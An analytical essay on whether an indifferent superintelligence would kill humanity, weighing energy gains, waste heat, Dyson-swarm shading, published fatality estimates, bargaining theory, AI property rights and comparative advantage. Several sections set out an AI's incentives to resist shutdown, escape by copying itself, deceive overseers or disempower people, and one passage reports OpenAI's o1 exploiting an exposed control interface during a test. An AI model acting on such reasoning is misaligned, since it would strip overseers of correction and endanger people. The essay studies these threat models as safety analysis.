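People often ask Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), why an AI would bother with Earth when it could mine asteroids. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares replies that an indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, meaning everything alive on Earth. He argues that the biosphere is worth harvesting if burning it releases more energy than collecting it takes.

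Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day. That is roughly right for land. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it on land, and burning them would release about 2 × 10²² joules, or about eight days of the sunlight that reaches the land surface. That is also more than 170 years of output from today's grid, so it could be valuable to an AI that was just starting out. The Sun emits the same amount in about 50 microseconds.

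An AI with a Dyson swarm would therefore gain very little from the biosphere, but it would still gain something. Soares adds that extra energy early on would speed up the AI's expansion. Because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, an AI that started sooner could reach more of them.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about sunlight. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. He applies that fraction to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, and gets $77. Arnault could afford to give you $77, but he won't do it just because he is rich. Even if he spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he would run out of money after 2.2 billion of them, and giving you $77 probably wouldn't be one of them. An AI that left a gap for Earth in its swarm of solar collectors would likewise have slightly less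 energy for everything it wanted, so it would need some reason to leave the gap.

In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to keeping a pile of 41 stones at home. Almost anyone could afford to do it, and almost nobody does. (The page gives the correct fraction for Earth's sunlight, but the percentage beside it is 100 times too large.)

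Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay thought Arnault was a poor example. One pointed out that he gives millions to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another said that people would not be asking the AI for a gift, only to keep the sunlight they already have. Most billionaires would probably agree to that, but they would do so because they care about other people, or at least see a difference between refusing a gift and taking someone's property. An indifferent AI would lose the same amount of energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight, whoever had a right to it.

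### Why an AI would want all the sunlight

Yudkowsky's comparison assumes that at least one AI will want all the sunlight it can get, rather than a few gigawatts. His first reason is that if an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that built it would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer, and he expects training on ever harder problems to make them more relentless.

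He cites a hacking test that OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. The computer that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start because of a bug in the test. The model scanned the network and found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake. It then started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer.

This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but weaker evidence that it will produce an AI that wants unlimited energy. The model persisted at a task someone had given it, and an AI could work just as hard at a task that has a natural end. Still, the argument doesn't require every AI to want more. If only one of several superintelligences keeps expanding, it will take the sunlight unless the others stop it.

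### Waste heat

An AI could make Earth uninhabitable without taking energy from the biosphere, because machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate how much of this heat a planet like Earth could take and remain habitable.

Human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat matters little today outside large cities. To see what growth would do, Balbi and Lingam balance the energy that Earth absorbs against the energy it radiates, which rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Their equation can be written as

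**ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^¼ − 1]**

where ΔT is the warming, T₀ is today's average surface temperature (288 kelvin, or 15°C), Q is the waste heat and F is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre.

After nine doublings, energy use would be 512 times today's level and Q would be about 20.5 watts per square metre. That is 8.6% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and the equation gives 6.0°C of warming. The true figure would probably be higher, since the equation leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Balbi and Lingam cite a modelling study in which a rapid rise of about 6°C was enough to collapse global biodiversity. Another three doublings would bring the warming to about 40°C, close to the level at which Earth could start losing its water to space.

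Nine doublings would take 27 years if energy use doubled every three years, or nine months if it doubled every month.

These figures apply to energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up, such as the energy in nuclear or fossil fuel. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because much of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed Earth anyway. They still add some, because they reflect less light than the surface they cover. If panels covered the whole planet and reflected nothing, the same equation gives about 27°C of warming, and people would have nowhere to grow food.

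Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI might boil the oceans to cool its computers. Boiling them away would absorb about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, which would take about 11,000 years to supply at 512 times today's energy use. The warming would seriously endanger people long before that. The AI would have reason to limit the heat, since computers are harder to cool on a hot planet, but many chips can run at temperatures that would kill a person.

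Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares in the comments, thinks damage to the climate from rapid industrial growth is a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. One reason to agree is that waste heat becomes a severe problem after about nine doublings of today's energy use, whereas matching the Sun's output would take 44.

### Shade

An AI could avoid overheating Earth by moving its industry into space, as the argument for restraint suggests. But a Dyson swarm of solar collectors inside Earth's orbit would block sunlight from reaching Earth. If the collectors covered 1% of a sphere around the Sun, Earth would lose about 1% of its light. People might barely notice that loss, but fewer than seven doublings would take the swarm from 1% to complete coverage.

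Soares expects the biosphere to freeze, while his page with Yudkowsky warns that the swarm's infrared radiation could cook Earth. Either could happen, depending on where the heat goes. Most of the energy a swarm captures has to leave it as infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes a search for alien swarms based on this radiation. If the swarm radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power as it does now, but plants can't grow on infrared. If it sent the heat away from Earth, the planet would freeze.

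To keep Earth lit, the AI would have to maintain a gap in its solar collectors that moved with the planet. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so they would keep drifting into the gap. Each one would have to steer aside, turn edge-on, or follow an orbit timed to avoid passing between Earth and the Sun.

The gap could also lose the AI more energy than Yudkowsky's figure suggests. Because the Sun appears as a wide disc, a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a hole about 860,000 km across for Earth to receive its full sunlight. Most of the light passing through the hole would miss Earth. Unless collectors farther out caught that light, the AI would lose about one part in 73,000 of the Sun's output, equivalent to $2.3 million of Arnault's fortune.

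Another option is to put the whole swarm beyond Earth's orbit, where it can't cast a shadow on Earth. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) finds that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar cells only if the sphere extended beyond Earth's orbit. Even then, its heat would warm the planet. A partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could generate 4% of the Sun's power while warming Earth by less than 3°C. That is about 4 trillion times the output of today's grid, so an AI could become extremely powerful without ending life on Earth.

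But sunlight there is about 30 times weaker than at Mercury's distance, so the AI would need about 30 times the collecting area for the same power, and its swarm would grow more slowly. Peters estimates that the partial sphere would take 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, about 40% of Mercury's mass. An AI that wanted to expand quickly would probably build close to the Sun first, unless it had a reason to protect Earth.

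### The price of sparing Earth

Christiano first criticizes Soares for not estimating how much an AI would gain by killing humanity. Christiano guesses that it would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of that gain comes from avoiding a delay, because keeping Earth livable would require the AI to build its early industry more carefully. He thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year, but he would guess hours or days if AI progress were as fast as MIRI's researchers tend to expect.

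Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reaches a similar figure in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He estimates that AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

Neither shows the calculation, but a rough version supports them. A probe leaving today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light-year, which removes one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable volume. A month's delay removes about one part in 66 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

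The resources an AI would give up also depend on what it preserves. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing food under lamps might take 100 times as much power, which is still far less than lighting the whole planet would take. Greenblatt notes that an AI that cared only slightly about people might keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take about a trillionth of its resources.

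None of these sacrifices is small enough to protect people from an AI that doesn't care about them at all, and Soares and Greenblatt agree on this. Greenblatt writes that if AIs had effectively all power, no concern for people and no outside incentive to spare them, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion.

They disagree about how likely an AI is to have some small motive for sparing people. Christiano thinks even a very weak motive could be enough, because sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would gladly spend more than that on protecting the environment, or on treating fictional characters well. He doubts that anyone can be confident that an AI would have no such preference. Soares replies that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes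 more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. He thinks an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but might then replace people with a version it liked better.

### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt puts numbers on these possibilities. He assumes that a takeover has happened, meaning that AIs have gained effectively all power against people's wishes. In that case he estimates about a 25% chance of human extinction and expects about 50% of the people alive at the time to die. He counts any change to a person that they would consider as bad as death. He calls these rough notes on a very speculative subject, and reaches his totals by adding up three causes:

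- **Industrial expansion.** Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs will have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care slightly or because someone else would pay them to. He sees about a 20% chance that such a small motive would not be enough. After allowing for stronger motives, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity at 25%, including a 15% chance of extinction.
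- **AIs that want to harm people.** Training might leave an AI with preferences about people that lead it to kill them or alter them drastically. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.
- **The takeover itself.** An AI might kill people to win power or to keep it. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects this to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

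The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds about 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to roughly half.

Most of the survivors in these estimates depend on the 85% figure, which covers AIs that care about people or expect something in return for sparing them. If an AI is indifferent and has no such incentive, Greenblatt's own premise implies that nearly everyone dies. People sometimes cite estimates like these as evidence that an AI would probably leave some of humanity alive, but that conclusion depends mostly on the AI having one of those reasons to spare people.

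The 85% figure is also a guess that others dispute. One reader of the post on Redwood's site agreed with much of the reasoning but put the chance that AIs would care even a little, for any of these reasons, at no more than 10–15%. In comments on the LessWrong copy of his post, Greenblatt later raised his own estimates to about a 35% chance that expansion would kill most people and about a 25% chance of something like extinction.

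### Does slight care earn a slight share?

Greenblatt's argument assumes that an AI that cares slightly about people would use a small share of its resources on them. A LessWrong commenter called this a fallacy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, if sparing Earth required the AI to give up a single galaxy, that might be only a billionth of what it could reach, but it would still be a hundred billion stars. An AI that cared slightly about people might care more about what it could do with those stars.

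Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of caring where an AI will give up a billionth of its resources, however large they turn out to be. People often behave this way. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. The commenter accepted that this describes people, but doubted that it describes AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for getting results.

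The two kinds of caring can lead to opposite decisions. The reader on Redwood's site imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion units by killing 8 billion people, so it would spare them if that meant giving up fewer than 8 million stars. It would therefore leave the Solar System alone. But it would kill them if sparing them meant giving up a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. An AI that set aside a billionth of everything for people could give up that galaxy, as long as it could reach at least a billion galaxies of that size.

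A small budget for keeping humans alive might also buy less than it seems to. As one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed, air and food are cheap today because Earth supplies them. If other AIs were taking the planet apart, each person would need an expensive artificial habitat. An AI willing to pay $1 to keep someone alive might not pay for a habitat.

Greenblatt's view that an AI would probably spare people if it cared about them slightly therefore depends on how the AI's preferences are structured as well as how strong they are. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour people who happened to be using some of it. He also notes that people and organisations rarely pursue the goals that take the fewest resources and matter least to them, though he thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at pursuing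 them.

### Impatience and rivalry

The claim that an AI would lose little by waiting assumes that it values the distant future almost as much as the present. Economists describe an agent's patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values the next period relative to this one. An AI with a monthly discount factor of 0.99 would lose 1% of the value of its whole future by waiting a month. That is hundreds of millions of times as much as the one part in 66 billion that a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would also have less to gain from a slow takeover, and might prefer to make a deal with people.

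Rivalry can make even a patient AI act as if it were impatient. Suppose two AIs have equal capacity, meaning industry and computing power, and each doubles its capacity every month. If one pauses for a month to protect Earth, the other ends up with twice as much, leaving the one that paused with a third of the total instead of half. Unless it can catch up, it will still have the smaller share when the two divide the Sun's output. An AI without rivals could pause for the same month and lose almost nothing.

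If two AIs each start with 50% and one delays by time *d* while the other keeps doubling every *D*, the one that delays ends up with a share of **1 / (1 + 2^(d/D))**. The table shows the results.

| Doubling time | After a day's delay | After a month's delay | After a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 49.4% | 33.3% | 0.02% |
| One year | 49.95% | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| Three years | 49.98% | 49.5% | 44.2% |

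Even the smallest loss in the table, about 0.02 percentage points for a day's delay, is millions of times what a lone AI would lose by waiting a month. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for people would not accept any of the losses in the table. This is why Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Going a few days faster barely increases the total resources available to the AIs, but it can greatly increase one AI's share.

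Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. Rival AIs might also agree in advance how to divide the Solar System, so that none would lose its share by slowing down. They would have to trust each other to keep the agreement, or be able to verify that they were keeping it. But an agreement would only reduce how much the AIs lose by sparing Earth. If none of them cared about people, they could divide up Earth as well, and one commenter on Soares's post pointed out that they might leave humanity out of the negotiations.

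Protecting Earth also gets harder as the number of AIs grows. *The Ĝ Infrared Search* suggests that a Dyson swarm might not need a central plan, since it could grow as many separate groups sought more energy. In that case, nobody would be in charge of keeping a gap open for Earth's sunlight. Any AI could take that sunlight by putting its own collectors in the gap, even if all the others had left it clear.

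## Would removing humanity be safer for an AI than living alongside it?

An AI could have a reason to kill people even if it gained no energy by doing so, because they might switch it off, change its goals or build a rival to it. Giving up Earth's share of sunlight would barely affect an AI with a Dyson swarm, but if people switched the AI off early, it would never build the swarm. The threat from humans (H in the first section's inequality) could therefore matter far more than the grid.

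### People as a threat

In Soares's version of this argument, humans could threaten an AI by building a rival as well as by shutting it down. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, and the second might want the same matter and sunlight for a different purpose. Even an AI far stronger than any human army could have reason to worry about an opponent as capable as itself.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) focuses on people's power to override an AI. Suppose an AI has a goal that will take ten years to achieve. If there is a 20% chance that people will intervene in that time, and this would destroy half of what the AI could have achieved, its expected loss is 10% of that total. The same calculation works for almost any goal that takes time, so an AI with such a goal would do better if people were less likely to intervene.

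Clark's claim holds only for an AI that sees no benefit in being corrected. An AI that is unsure what its goal should be, or that expects people to catch its mistakes, might prefer them to keep the off-switch. Clark also excludes goals that an AI could achieve by starting a process that carries on without it. Under these conditions the claim is close to true by definition, as Clark admits. It establishes that the AI has an incentive to weaken human control, but not that it would kill anyone to do so.

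The AI could also put up with the risk, make itself indispensable, or influence the people who hold the switch. To compare these options, Clark works out what each would gain the AI over simply putting up with the risk. For killing people, the gain is roughly

**q(d − S) − (1 − q)(d′ − d) − c**

where q is the chance of success, d is the expected loss from human intervention, S is the value of what people supply (L in the first section), d′ is the loss if a failed attack provokes people to intervene, and c is the cost of the attempt.

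Suppose an AI's goal is worth 100 units, d is 10 and S is 4 (both invented values), and a failed attack would lose the AI everything. With a 90% chance of success, attacking would lose it 3.6 units on average, even if the attempt used no resources. With a 99% chance, it would gain about 5 units on average, minus the resources used. The break-even chance of success, ignoring those resources, is just under 94%. But if people supplied more than 10 units, killing them would be a mistake even if success were certain.

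Employees and companies face a similar choice about the bosses and regulators who can stop them, and they almost never choose murder. As Clark points out, they lobby, withhold information and make themselves hard to replace. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an employee who killed a regulator would be tried for murder and the regulator would soon be replaced, while a superintelligence might have a much better chance of getting away with it.

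### Guarding people instead

An AI could also escape human control without hurting anyone, for example by copying itself to computers that people can't reach and building its own power supply. Clark calls this "bypass". The AI would have to replace whatever people had supplied, but it would no longer risk being switched off, and a quiet escape is less likely than an attack to provoke a response.

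An AI would have to disempower only a few people to avoid being switched off. Clark guesses that the leading AI companies and their regulators employ about 20,000 people, or roughly one person in 400,000. Others could replace them, so the AI would probably have to control the data centres as well as the staff, but it still wouldn't have to kill the other 8 billion people.

An AI would need wider control to prevent a rival AI, since people anywhere might try to build one. But they would need advanced chips, so an AI that controlled the chip factories and large data centres could block most attempts without watching everybody.

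Even watching everybody would take very little of a mature AI's resources. Suppose it assigned each of 8 billion people a computer that drew one kilowatt. Together the computers would use 8 terawatts. That is more than twice the output of today's grid, and so too much for a young AI, but only about two parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

Guards would have to keep succeeding, though, while an AI would need to exterminate people only once. If the guards had a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year, they would have a 63% chance of failing at least once over a million years. This risk would matter to the AI only while a failure could still hurt it. After it had spread to other stars, people who broke free on Earth could threaten only a small part of what it owned, and any superintelligence they built would start far behind.

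Extermination has risks too. The AI would have to reach people in submarines, bunkers and remote settlements, and anyone it missed would have a strong reason to fight back. It needs only to end organised resistance to be safe. Greenblatt likewise expects a takeover itself to kill many people on average, but rarely everyone.

Killing people would therefore add very little to a mature AI's safety, as long as it could keep them from gaining power. They would survive under guard, with no say in what the AI did.

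### The bargaining model of war

The AI might also make a deal with people instead of fighting or guarding them. Countries face a similar choice, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders ever fight. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would be better off if they could agree on the likely result and skip the fighting.

His model works as follows:

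1. Two sides, A and B, disagree over how to divide something worth 1 in total.
2. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything.
3. Fighting costs A an amount c₁ and B an amount c₂, whoever wins.
4. On average, A can therefore expect p − c₁ from war, and B can expect 1 − p − c₂.
5. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is more than p − c₁ and less than p + c₂.

The gap between those two limits is c₁ + c₂, the total cost of the war. As long as that total is above zero, both sides prefer any deal within the gap to fighting.

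Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of defeating humanity, and each side would lose 5% of the total value at stake by fighting. The AI can expect 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 from war, and humans can expect 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. Any split that gives the AI between 85% and 95% is better for both sides than war. Humans would keep between 5% and 15%, even though they would probably have lost a war.

Where the deal lands in that range depends on who can make the final offer. If the AI knew exactly what people would accept, it could offer them barely more than 5%. And the whole range shrinks as the AI becomes stronger:

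| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Smallest share humans would accept | Largest share the AI would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| 99% | 1% | 0 | 2% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0 | 0.02% |

The top row is Fearon's own example, in which two players divide $100 and can pay $20 each to fight for all of it. In the bottom row, the AI has almost no reason to concede anything. If it were certain to win and lost nothing by fighting, humans could not insist on any share. War would still be wasteful, but humans would suffer all the losses.

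Christiano and Greenblatt estimate that sparing humanity would take about a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, or less. If war carried even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, a patient AI would do better to give up that billionth. On this model alone, people might be safe until the AI was almost perfectly sure of winning.

That safety would last only as long as people could still do some damage. The AI might offer to spare them if they handed over their weapons, data centres and chip factories. Once they did, it could kill them at almost no risk, and its reason for making the deal would be gone.

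### Why bargains fail

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational opponents fail to find a deal that both would prefer to war. They may have private information they can't safely share, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. He also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, but finds this explanation less convincing, since the sides can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another.

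Private information can make both sides too optimistic. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, while people think they have a 50% chance. If each side expects to lose the equivalent of 5% of the stakes by fighting, the AI will demand at least 85% and people will demand at least 45%. Those shares add up to 130%, so no split satisfies both. At least one side must be wrong about its chances, but neither knows which.

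Two sides that disagree about who would win a war could resolve the disagreement by comparing what they know, but each has reasons to lie or keep quiet. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were confident that they would win almost any war with Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought that if his country struck at once, its chances of winning were about 50 percent. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and revealing the evidence would have helped them prepare.

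An AI would face the same difficulty if its best weapon were an undiscovered flaw in the software that ran a country's power grid. The AI could prove its strength by telling people about the flaw, but they would then fix it. It could cause a blackout instead, but that might start the war it was trying to avoid.

Trust is harder when one side is quickly becoming stronger. Suppose people and an AI have ten years of resources to divide, worth one unit a year. This year each side has an even chance of winning a war, and from next year the AI's chance will be 95%. In a war, each side loses 5% of whatever remains to be divided.

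If people fight now, they can expect half of the ten units minus the half unit they lose by fighting, or 4.5. If they wait, the AI will be strong enough to limit them to 10% of the remaining nine units. Even if it gave them the whole unit from the first year, they would get at most 1.9 in total, so they would do better to fight now. But a guaranteed even split would be better for both sides than war, because each would get 5 units instead of an expected 4.5.

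This is a commitment problem. The even split would leave both sides better off, but the AI would have a reason to break the deal next year, and people would know it. Fearon argues that preventive wars come from this inability to make binding promises, rather than from one side's growth alone. People would therefore have a reason to attack now, and the AI might realise this and attack first.

### What this means for AI of human ability

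In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies this model to AIs with roughly human abilities. He deliberately excludes much stronger AIs. He compares them to people stepping on anthills, because the losses from fighting that make bargaining worthwhile fall towards zero when one side is vastly more powerful.

Goldstein thinks that AIs and people would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. They have never fought one, so neither side has a record to learn from. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into a probability of victory. Some weapons that work on people, such as germs, don't work on computers. He also expects many people to be overconfident, because they will keep thinking of AIs as obedient tools.

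Power could also shift faster between AIs and humans than it does between countries. AIs tend to improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain a skill suddenly, and might speed up their own development. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon which found that rational opponents can often keep the peace when power shifts gradually, because they can adjust their deal along the way. They would not have time to do this if power shifted suddenly.

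The off-switch is especially hard to bargain over, because an AI that accepts one, or people who give one up, will be weaker in every later negotiation. Goldstein compares this to disputes over strategic high ground, where whoever gets the territory can use it to demand more. Compromising doesn't solve the problem, since even a small concession changes who is stronger.

If a war did start, it might be hard to limit. Countries at war often respect boundaries that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians, partly because each side has something similar to protect. AIs might have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, and their data centres might be in the middle of human cities. Even if both sides preferred a limited war, they could end up fighting a total one because neither could tell where the other would stop.

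Goldstein suggests a remedy for each problem:

- **Disagreement about strength.** Researchers could build better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, run war games, and study how AIs work internally.
- **Rapid shifts in power.** Governments could cap the growth of AI capabilities and stop AIs from improving other AIs.
- **Missing boundaries.** People could give AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publish a "price list" that matched each human city to a group of AI computers. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed a similar list for nuclear war in 1955.

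He also suggests more trade, and letting AIs take part in democratic politics, since democracies rarely fight each other.

Some of these remedies could work against each other. Better tests would help both sides agree on who was stronger today, but they might also show people that AIs were about to overtake them, which would give people a reason to attack now. A territory in Antarctica would give AIs something to lose, but also a place to become independent of people. The cap on capabilities looks most useful because it addresses the commitment problem directly, though people would have to be able to enforce it.

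### Contracts and property for AIs

Goldstein develops the idea of trade further with Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe a game in which people and an AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking means switching the AI off for good or reprogramming it. For the AI, it means killing people or permanently taking away their power. These illustrative payoffs show how the game works:

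| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

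Salib and Goldstein argue that current law pushes people and AIs into this game. AIs are the property of the companies that make them, and a company has good reason to replace an AI whose goals differ from its own. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals, a replacement that shares 80% is more valuable to the owner. An AI that expects to be replaced has a reason to resist. Threatening to punish it would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off.

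Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would work. People couldn't credibly promise to respect the right as AIs became more powerful. Any benefit to AIs would also be a loss for people, so people would always have a reason to revoke the right. A treaty in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would fail too, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue.

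They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might sell people a cancer treatment in return for computing time to pursue its own goals. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would gain from it. Over many years, those gains could exceed what either side could win by attacking.

In the game above, trade would have to add more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace, because that is the extra amount an attacker gets. Suppose trade is worth 100 a year to the AI. If its yearly discount factor is 0.9, all its future trade is worth about 1,000 today, and attacking is still the better choice. At 0.99, the same trade is worth about 10,000, and peace is better. So the proposal works best for a patient AI, if the trade lasts.

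Even then, trade doesn't remove the risk of war. If the AI expects people to attack, it still gets 1,000 by attacking first and nothing by waiting. With trade, peace and war are both stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

Property would give AIs something to lose, which Salib and Goldstein see as a further advantage. A court can fine an AI that owns something, and the fine might deter fraud or violence when the threat of being switched off does not. An AI that could earn a living legally would also have less reason to escape.

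The most serious objection is that an AI could spend its earnings on robots, power stations and chip factories until it no longer needed people or feared their courts. Salib and Goldstein consider this and think the rights, if they have any effect, are more likely to help than to harm. But the trade that gives an AI a reason to keep the peace could also pay for a shift in power that later makes the peace unstable. Limits on what AIs could buy would make the proposal safer, although the AIs would have a reason to get around them.

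Another objection is that people could break their promises to AIs. They could repeal AIs' property rights as easily as a right not to be switched off, especially if they were frightened or if AIs had become very rich. Trade gives people a reason to keep the law, but governments have sometimes seized the property of productive minorities at great cost to their own economies.

The game also treats humanity as a single player. In practice an AI would deal with competing companies and governments, and it might trade peacefully with most of them while one tried to shut it down. These divisions make it harder for humans to keep promises to the AI. They could also make attacking people harder to justify, because some people might want to protect the AI.

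### How the danger changes with power

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power. People can control a weaker AI regardless of its goals, while a much stronger one might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. They add that even a superintelligence might count as moderately powerful if people still had something worth buying.

A weak AI that still depends on people would do itself great harm by attacking them, and it probably wouldn't survive. But if it expected its owner to replace it next month, it would have almost nothing to lose and might accept poor odds. Hiding or copying itself elsewhere would usually be safer than fighting, so the most likely early signs of self-preservation are deception and escape rather than mass killing.

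The danger of war between an AI and humanity is probably greatest when they are close in strength. The AI might then have a real chance of winning, while people could still stop it if they acted soon. Both sides would benefit greatly from a deal, but this is also when they would find it hardest to trust one, because each would have reason to hide its abilities and would know that the balance of power could change within months.

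A superintelligence that had come through this period without killing people could defeat them easily, so it would have little need to. It would already control the chip factories and could prevent a rebellion with a tiny share of its power. An indifferent AI would still weigh the small risk of leaving people alive against the small effort of killing them. Because both would be so close to zero, its choice would probably depend on other things, such as how much it wanted Earth's resources and whether living people were useful to it.

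## Would an AI gain more from a living humanity than from what would replace it?

Even once machines run the grid, an AI might benefit from people, who could work for it, trade with it or teach it something. These benefits count towards L in the first section's inequality. But people also use land, energy and metals that the AI could give to its own machines. An indifferent AI would keep people for these benefits only if they were worth more to it than whatever would replace them.

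### Comparative advantage

The economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The gain depends on how much of one product each country gives up to make another. The country that gives up less has a comparative advantage in making that product.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 computer chips or mine 50 kg of zinc, while a town can make 1 chip or mine 10 kg of zinc. The AI is better at both, but for each kilogram of zinc it gives up two chips, while the town gives up only a tenth of a chip. If they trade at one chip per kilogram, the AI can buy the town's 10 kg for 10 chips. Mining that zinc itself would have taken time in which it could make 20 chips. The town gets 10 chips for an hour's work instead of 1.

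Some people therefore expect that humans will always have something to offer. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that computing power is scarce, so machines have to specialise, which leaves people the jobs where human judgment and physical presence are still most efficient.

But the example compares trade only with not trading, and the AI could also take over the town. Suppose its machines could mine 30 kg of zinc an hour on the town's land, after covering their own upkeep. That would save the AI time worth 60 chips an hour, compared with 10 from trade. The town would still have a comparative advantage in zinc, but the AI would gain six times as much by removing the town as by trading with it.

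Yudkowsky, of MIRI, makes this objection in his essay on sunlight. He compares trading with a superintelligence for Earth's sunlight to getting $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if Arnault valued the cookie at more than $77, he wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere. To keep their sunlight through trade, people would have to turn it into something that a superintelligence valued more than what it could make from the same light. He adds that the textbook arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Real workers need food and space, which may be worth more than their labour.

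*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) traces the problem to ownership. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal trade cloth for wine, and each can refuse if it would do better alone. If an English dictator conquered Portugal, he would still give the Portuguese the jobs they were relatively best at, but he would decide whether they benefited. Their alternative to working for him would be death rather than self-sufficiency. Comparative advantage doesn't determine whether keeping them would be worthwhile for him.

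Human labour is also less valuable to an AI than the textbook example suggests, because working with people takes time and effort. A commenter on that post gives the example of a toddler who offers to cook your dinner from $77 worth of ingredients. You might turn down the offer even if the toddler worked for free, because of the supervision and the wasted food. An AI might likewise turn down human help if it had to wait for slow workers and check everything they did.

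An AI can also copy itself. A reply to *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage* points out that a person who wants to compute prime numbers has limited time, and so gains by letting others grow food. An AI that is short of time can run more copies of itself. It would then be short of energy and materials, which people also use.

### What happened to the horses

Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) introduced the now-standard counterexample. It quotes a passage on how tractors reduced the need for draft horses, and how owners sold many of them for slaughter. A commenter on the 2024 post gives figures for the United States: about 20 million horses in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and 6.65 million more recently. The commenter rejects Yudkowsky's suggestion that horses went to glue factories, but the passage quoted in 2012 shows that many were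 slaughtered.

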